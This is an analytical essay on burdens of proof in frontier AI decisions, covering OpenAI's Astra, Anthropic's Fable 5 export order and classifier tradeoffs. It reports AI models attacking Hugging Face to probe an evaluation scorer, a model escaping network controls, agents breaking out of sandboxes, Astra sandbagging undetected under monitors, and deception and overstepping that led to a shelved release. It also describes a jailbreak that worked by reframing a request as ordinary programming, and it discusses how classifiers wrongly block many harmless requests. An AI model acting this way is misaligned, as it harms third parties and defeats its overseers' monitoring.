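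In February 2026, OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity. A model has High capability in this area if it can write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex system card* again reported no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but added that "we cannot rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough". Irregular, a security company that tested the model, found that it did well on narrow tasks but completed none of the longer scenarios in one benchmark. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* described the High classification as a "conservative deployment posture". If OpenAI had required proof of danger, GPT-5.3-Codex might well not have received the extra safeguards, which included sending suspicious requests to a weaker model.

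Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would mean restricting every model, because no test reduces the probability of danger to zero. In practice, OpenAI has waited for a warning sign. It wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'", but it judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below that level. The standard therefore works much like the *prima facie* case in Weeramantry's dissent, in which the developer must answer once there is some evidence of danger. It is unclear how much evidence is enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not attach a probability to "cannot rule out" when they announced these decisions.

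Even a low probability of danger can justify safeguards, because their drawbacks are much smaller than those of withholding the model. Someone who thinks that *H* = *B* should withhold a model only if the chance of danger is above 50%. If the drawbacks of safeguards equal a hundredth of *B* and the safeguards prevent half of *H*, the same person should add them once that chance exceeds about 2%. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution other developers should copy. That praise is easier to agree with because OpenAI added safeguards rather than cancelling the product.

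### Astra reaches the next threshold

OpenAI's threshold above High is "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced, based on preliminary tests of Astra, that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

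The evidence behind the second statement was much stronger. In tests led by experts, Astra escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have worked on a Critical model under the older controls for another 25 days. The precaution was right in this case, but we can't infer from one case how often such precautions are right.

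OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical. Its framework doesn't ban Critical models, and the company, which judged both the danger and the safeguards itself, believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

One of those safeguards is the model's own refusal. OpenAI tested it with *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 59%. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch what gets through, and it gave only selected testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber skills.

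The safeguards also burden people who mean no harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Outsiders have trouble weighing these burdens against the benefits. A review of OpenAI's earlier release, *ChatGPT Agent*, called the company's standard for protecting a High model against theft so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

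### An inconclusive trial under both defaults

Most evidence about biological danger comes from substitute tasks, so a trial with real people in a laboratory is unusually valuable. In one such trial, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet only. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

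These percentages represent about four people and five people. If two more people in the language-model group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues also pooled results from the individual tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that people with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The interval around this estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

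Under default-allow, a government that wants to restrict the models has to show that they provide uplift. The government can't show this from the trial, because the interval includes 1, which means no effect. If the rule is instead default-deny and the developer has to show that uplift is below 2, the developer can't do so either, because the interval extends to 2.62. With the same trial result, the models are therefore unrestricted under the first rule and restricted under the second.

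What each side can prove also depends on the standard of proof. If we treat the range as a 95% interval and assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped at all and a 13% chance that they at least doubled success. If the required confidence were 75%, the government could show that the models help and the developer could show that they do not double success, but neither could do so if it were 95%.

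The two sides would then have to argue about what amount of help is unacceptable. If it is a doubling, the 13% can go into the formula *B*/(*B* + *H*), and restriction is the better choice if wrongly allowing the models would be more than about seven times as bad as wrongly restricting them. Many people would accept that ratio for biological weapons, especially if the restriction were a classifier that most users never notice, but fewer would if it took the models away from everyone.

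A larger trial would help. It would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual 5% significance level. But the novices used models from mid-2025, and developers had released better ones before the results came out. Such a trial can show whether a developer was right to restrict an old model, but it cannot clear a new one in time for release unless the developer delays the release or has good reason to think the new model is no more capable than the one tested.

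### Why a clean result means less for newer models

Some tests are now too easy to find the limits of the best models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. OpenAI had a similar problem when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI also worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

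A perfect score is good evidence that a model is dangerous, but it sets only a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer that must show its model is below the next threshold needs an upper bound, which an easy test cannot provide. Anthropic noted in 2025 that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, a developer that runs out of hard tests should restrict more models, even if none has shown new danger.

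Models also recognise some tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is about 8%, which is close to the true rate. If it recognises 90% of them, the measured rate is only 1%. The model in the study may also have recognised tests without writing that it had, so the true share could be higher than 20.6%.

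Tests can also understate how well a model behaves in ordinary use. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described a study of models that often reason about how someone will test or score them. These models respected warnings more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the scores were useful for comparing models. The scores are less useful for showing that a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit, which a threshold or safety case usually requires.

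OpenAI also monitors a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This became harder with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall.

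Deliberate underperformance could not have produced Astra's Critical rating, because a model cannot fake a working attack. But a later model could hide an ability and be wrongly rated "not reached". Underperformance is therefore most serious for a developer that must prove its model lacks an ability, and it makes little difference to a government trying to prove danger from a successful attack.

The evidence on Astra's behaviour was also mixed. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the work. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.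 In September 2026, The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's result alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. The number of clean tests limits what a developer can claim, as in the 3/*n* calculation, but this disagreement suggests that the choice of tests can matter more.

### Whether developers keep their own rules

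A company that sets its own burden of proof can also change it. In 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time it reached its ASL-3 level of safeguards, it would have defined the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported in 2025 that the company had released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, but outsiders could hardly check this without a public definition.

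The larger change came in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025 Anthropic had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

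There is a reasonable argument for this exception. If a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model, pausing prevents less harm, so *H* is smaller. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them pauses. The exception also makes the burden depend on how far ahead Anthropic is, which the company has to estimate without seeing its competitors' unreleased models. Before the change, Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Now it can continue if the race is close, which is probably when the temptation to skimp on safeguards is greatest.

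OpenAI paused in 2026, but only after an accident. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. It had protected its own research less well, and had not monitored every research run in which a model could use tools.

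OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed, and the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered. OpenAI restarted the large run after putting in place new security and safety requirements that it had itself judged sufficient.

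On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to train offline got through a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, Mint reported. Unless OpenAI classed the alert as less serious, staff missed the 30-minute deadline in its August rule by about two hours. A rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue does little good if the activity continues during the investigation.

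OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause did more than delay training, because OpenAI used it to find flaws in its research environment. Teams of its agents tried to break out, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as it disclosed later that month.

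The standard for resuming was still modest. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted OpenAI as saying that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that were difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would notice, could still exist. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

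OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's deception and overstepping, not on the basis of a capability threshold. The model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but this did not make up for those problems. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI gave up an imminent product, so its standards evidently had some effect. But comparing a model with its predecessor shows only whether things are getting worse. If GPT-6 Astra was already too deceptive, a successor that matched it would be too.

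OpenAI had published system cards for GPT-6.2 by December. In November, it said it now trained frontier models without live internet access. Its decisions to advance a model to the next stage "may" go to an internal advisory group, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Governments have begun to give these frameworks legal weight. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework that covers the models subject to California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. A law that holds a developer to its framework attaches more serious consequences to a broken promise, though the developer may still be able to promise less next time. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported. Under its own rules, OpenAI asks its staff to show that work is safe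 enough to continue, but in court the state will ordinarily have to prove its claims, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

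## The United States order against Claude Fable 5

Five months before California sued OpenAI, the federal government forced two models off the market without going to court. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners doing defensive security work. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

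On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent he was worried that people could jailbreak the models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

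On 26 June, Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

Americans lost access to Fable even though the order did not forbid them to use it. Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users, and it would have violated the order if it had mistakenly given a foreign user access. In practice, every user was presumed foreign and had no way to prove otherwise.

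### A licence requirement in a private letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A letter also avoids the public notice and comment that a general rule would require. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

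The government did have a standard to meet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 statute that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get the item. But BIS itself decides whether the risk is unacceptable, and doesn't have to convince anyone else before sending the letter.

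Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, confirmed to a House committee in July that the letter had not been reviewed by other agencies and had not needed to be (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement, so an application from Anthropic would have faced more scrutiny than the order itself.

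A court can review such an order afterwards. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority because using a model over the internet may not be an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

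Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply based on *distillation*, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model. If enough access lets a foreign company copy the model's abilities, access begins to look like a transfer of technology. But the export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled programs, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from them. It is hard to see why the possibility of such slow, difficult copying should count for a model but not for a program.

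The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, because they are information someone needs to build a cyberweapon. On this theory, Commerce could control the dangerous answers. But to justify blocking every foreign user from every answer, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were not blocking the dangerous ones.

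The order was also much broader than one of its stated grounds, a regulation on military intelligence in a defined set of countries. It covered, for example, a Canadian programmer fixing a payroll system. Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, did not explain what military intelligence services could do with the models. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, so there was little left for the court to block.

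### What Amazon's researchers found

The government's main known evidence was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers gave Fable code with security flaws. When it refused to look for them, the researchers got similar help by presenting the task as ordinary programming work.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Only Fable's safeguards kept its public users from the hacking capabilities of Mythos, and the researchers had bypassed them. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

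Anthropic gave a very different account that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, known flaws. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, in thousands of hours of pre-launch testing involving the US and UK governments. Anthropic suspected that no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones.

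Anthropic's best argument was about *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds beyond tools already available. It reported on 30 June that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this in its first statement, but every model it tested could write that code too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. An American export control can do little to keep a foreign intelligence service from using a Chinese model.

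Security experts made a similar argument in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter, which had more than 40 signatories on 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later. The experts argued that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers. SC Media reported that they also called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

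That last claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who signed the letter and had read Amazon's report, said the other signatories hadn't read it. The letter is therefore weak evidence about the bypass, though it is good evidence of what defenders stood to lose.

Moussouris gave the closest thing to an independent assessment. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read the report. The flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers, who needed several manual steps to turn Fable's output into working test scripts. She considered this ordinary defensive work and thought that blocking it would make the model worse at repairing code. Moussouris sits on a technical advisory committee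 at Commerce, so she was not simply an ally of the company, but Anthropic had chosen her and shown her the report.

Even on her account, the bypass could do harm. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same method to find flaws. Whether this matters depends on how much better Fable is at finding them than the tools the attacker already has.

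### A test that could have settled the dispute

Officials and Anthropic both drew more from Amazon's report than it could support. The researchers showed that the bypass worked on fairly easy tasks, and officials inferred that it gave people the full abilities of Mythos. Anthropic showed that weaker models could match the researchers' results, but this did not establish what else the researchers might have obtained with the same method.

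A direct test would have used tasks that only Mythos can do. Testers could collect 100 hacking tasks that Mythos 5 completes and every older model fails, then try the bypass on Fable. If Fable completes none of them, its success rate with this method is probably below about 3%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to safety cases. If it completes 40, the government has proved its case, and the comparison with Haiku becomes irrelevant. Anthropic had both models and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of Commerce. Such a test might have taken days, which was longer than Anthropic had.

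The two sides disagree about how long Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and provided no details of the threat, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). More than four hours passed between that call and the letter, so even on Anthropic's account the two sides had hours to argue.

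*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information during these talks but didn't promise to withdraw the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A White House official later called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Amodei's request was reasonable for someone whose product was legal and who had not seen the government's case. But Fable was still online, and officials who believed it was dangerous had to decide whether to leave it there while the argument continued.

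The government's best argument is that it could suspend the model first and settle the technical question later, which Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds persuasive. Suppose an attack made possible by Fable would be as bad as losing Fable for a year. A 19-day suspension is about a twentieth as bad, so it is worthwhile if its chance of preventing such an attack is above about 5%. If the attack would be ten times as bad, a chance of about 0.5% is enough.

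However, the chance of preventing an attack is small if the attacker can use Kimi instead. And nobody knew on 12 June that the suspension would last only 19 days.

The following Monday, Anthropic met officials and CAISI researchers at Commerce. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported that the talks ended without an agreement because the administration still believed users could disable some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic did not dispute that a bypass existed, but the two sides disagreed about how serious a bypass had to be to justify the order. Commerce had published no standard for deciding this.

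### Whether the secrecy was justified

Commerce had a good reason to keep the details of the bypass from the public until Anthropic had fixed it, because publishing a working method would have helped attackers. This reason didn't apply to Anthropic, which needed the details to fix the bypass.

Anthropic was better placed than New Zealand had been when it sued France over nuclear tests. Anthropic had the model and had probably identified the right report. It also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, and Fable had been public for only three days, so it could in principle have searched all customer use for signs of the bypass. But it could show only that the flaws Amazon reported were minor, not that officials were wrong about a threat they hadn't described.

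The government may also have had intelligence that it could safely show only to a judge, such as a warning that a foreign service planned to use Fable. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. His answers suggest that someone evaluated the risk, but they don't reveal what the evaluation found or how it compared Fable with other models.

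Secrecy about the standard is much harder to defend. Commerce could have announced how serious a bypass must be before it restricts a model, and what a company must do to have the restriction lifted, without helping attackers. The Atlantic Council criticised the lack of public criteria because a company cannot plan around a standard it doesn't know. The secrecy also encouraged suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

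### From a legal product to an approved one

Before 12 June, Anthropic could offer Fable without permission, and the government had to find a reason to stop it. Then, for 18 days, Anthropic had to convince Commerce that Fable was safe enough, without knowing what level of safety Commerce required. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Approval normally comes from a licensing authority, but Congress had not created one for AI models.

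If Commerce had insisted on a model that nobody could jailbreak, Anthropic could never have met the burden. Officials eventually accepted less. Anthropic retrained a classifier to block the reported method, and says CAISI's testers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the testers thought so of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the government needed to keep the model offline until the new ones were ready, although this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

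According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), Anthropic also made three commitments, which Lutnick listed in his letter lifting the controls: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. Separately, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

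Most of these promises concern Anthropic's future conduct, so the lifting of the order is weak evidence of whether Fable was dangerous in June. A company that cannot sell its best model has a reason to accept such terms even if it could prove that the model is safe. The government could get the promises without proving that the model was dangerous.

The government can also impose the same kind of control again. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to voluntarily show their models to the government before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not do so. Developers may still decline, but they know from the order against Fable that their models could be restricted.

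In late June, OpenAI agreed to a White House request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It objected, however, that it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

Officials had even less to prove in this case than in Anthropic's. An order at least has to cite a law, and someone can challenge it in court. If a company agrees to a request, even out of fear of an order, its customers have no order to challenge.

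### What courts required of the Pentagon

The courts have said more about an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and excluded its models from Pentagon systems and contractors' defence work.

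One of these laws is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that, to use the Act, Hegseth found in writing that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, that removing it was necessary to protect national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also found that the matter was urgent enough to act immediately.

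On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld this designation two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern that Claude might not perform as expected in military operations. The government did not have to show that Anthropic had bad motives. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, but the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that was open about its restrictions.

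The other law required more of the government, which had to show a risk that "an adversary" would sabotage or subvert a system. In August, a federal court in California held that Anthropic's good-faith enforcement of its contract terms did not meet that standard. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The government lost under one law and won under the other on much the same facts, largely because the laws required it to prove different things. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling, but the designation upheld in that ruling remained in force.

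Even under the Washington court's undemanding review, Anthropic had protections that it lacked in the Fable case. The judges rejected its due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly explained its reasons and given the company a chance to contest them. Lutnick's letter came with no specific explanation and told Anthropic to apply for a licence. The Pentagon was mainly deciding what the military and its contractors could use, whereas the Fable order took a product away from the public, so the loss from a mistaken restriction, *B*, was probably much larger for Fable. The government had to show less to restrict Fable than to exclude Claude from defence work, when it should have had to show more unless the danger was proportionately larger.

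## Blocked requests and vetted users in cybersecurity and biology

After Commerce lifted its order, Anthropic no longer had to convince the government that Fable 5 was safe, but its customers still had to get their requests past Fable's classifiers. Those classifiers cannot check whether someone who claims permission to attack a bank's computers has it.

### How the classifiers sort requests

After Fable's return, Anthropic described four categories of cybersecurity request. Fable is meant to block everything in the first, *prohibited use*, which includes ransomware, other malware, data theft and sabotage of power or water systems. Defenders also use some of these techniques, and regularly practise evading antivirus software, but Anthropic judges that such help benefits attackers far more.

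*High-risk dual use* includes writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and *penetration testing*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Anthropic accepts that much of this is everyday work for security professionals, and that whether it is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. A classifier can't check either, so Fable blocks these requests "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

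*Low-risk dual use*, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other models can also find, is mostly defensive. Fable allows many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction". Anthropic wants Fable to allow *benign use*, such as debugging, installing patches and analysing logs, but expects some mistaken blocks there too.

The blocks in the last two categories come from what Anthropic calls the *safety margin*. With this margin, Anthropic says, "a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier". The user therefore bears a demanding burden of persuasion and can meet it only by wording the request well. Anthropic can adjust the margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

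When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. This fallback makes *B*, the loss from restricting someone harmless, much smaller than a refusal would. It also makes *H* smaller, because the block denies an attacker only the help that Opus 4.8 would not give. If Opus 4.8 is just as good at the task, the block achieves nothing, even against an attacker.

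### What the published figures cover

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This early figure covers all users, including people who never ask about security or biology, so the rate could be much higher among people who work in those fields. If they accounted for 4% of sessions, and all of their sessions but no others triggered a block, the average would be only 4%. The figure also predates the retraining that followed the government's order.

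The retrained classifier blocks the technique reported by Amazon's researchers more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure applies only to that technique. Before launch, an outside tester got no help from Fable with harmful requests made in a single message, even using 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test of longer tasks.

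Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. It launched Fable with a block on almost all biology because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which cut fallbacks to another model by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). This mostly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists could not yet use Fable for their research.

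Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported in September that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. In November, Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60% in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the two measurements are comparable, about 16 of every 100 original blocks remain.

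Part of the first cut came from Anthropic changing its rules to let people use Fable to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Anthropic says the second cut left the safeguards as robust as before. If so, the blocks it removed had protected nobody, although Anthropic may have needed a better classifier to identify those blocks.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When attackers are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and that the classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. A million requests then include 100 malicious ones, and the classifier blocks 99 of them. It also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 blocked requests is malicious.

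The block can still be right at about a 1% chance of malice if wrongly answering an attacker (*H*) is more than about 101 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless user (*B*), under the *B*/(*B* + *H*) rule. Suppose answering a malicious request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a break-in that costs $1 million, an expected loss of $1,000. If a programmer loses $2 worth of time because Opus 4.8 answers instead, *H* is 500 times *B* and the block is justified. If the same request, with the same risk of an attack, comes from a penetration tester who would lose $500 worth of work, *H* is only twice *B* and the block isn't justified.

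In biology, the possible harm is much larger. If a malicious request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an epidemic that costs $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1 million. If malicious requests are as common as in the first example, that loss justifies a block that costs a researcher $500. If they are a hundred times rarer, *H* has to be about 10,000 times *B* to justify a block, and this one is no longer justified. The rate of malicious requests is very hard to estimate, because people who want a weapon have a strong reason to make their requests look like ordinary research.

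The safety margin has to be justified separately from the rest of the classifier. Suppose a wider margin raises the share of malicious requests caught from 99% to 99.9%, and the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 2%. Per million requests, it blocks about one more malicious request and 10,000 more harmless ones, so the loss from a malicious request (*H*) has to be about 11,000 times the loss from a mistaken block (*B*) to justify it. If *H* is $1,000 and *B* is $2, the original classifier is worth having but the wider margin isn't, which a company will miss if it looks only at the classifier's overall record.

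### How serious a jailbreak has to be

Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to supply the standard that was missing in the dispute over Fable. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

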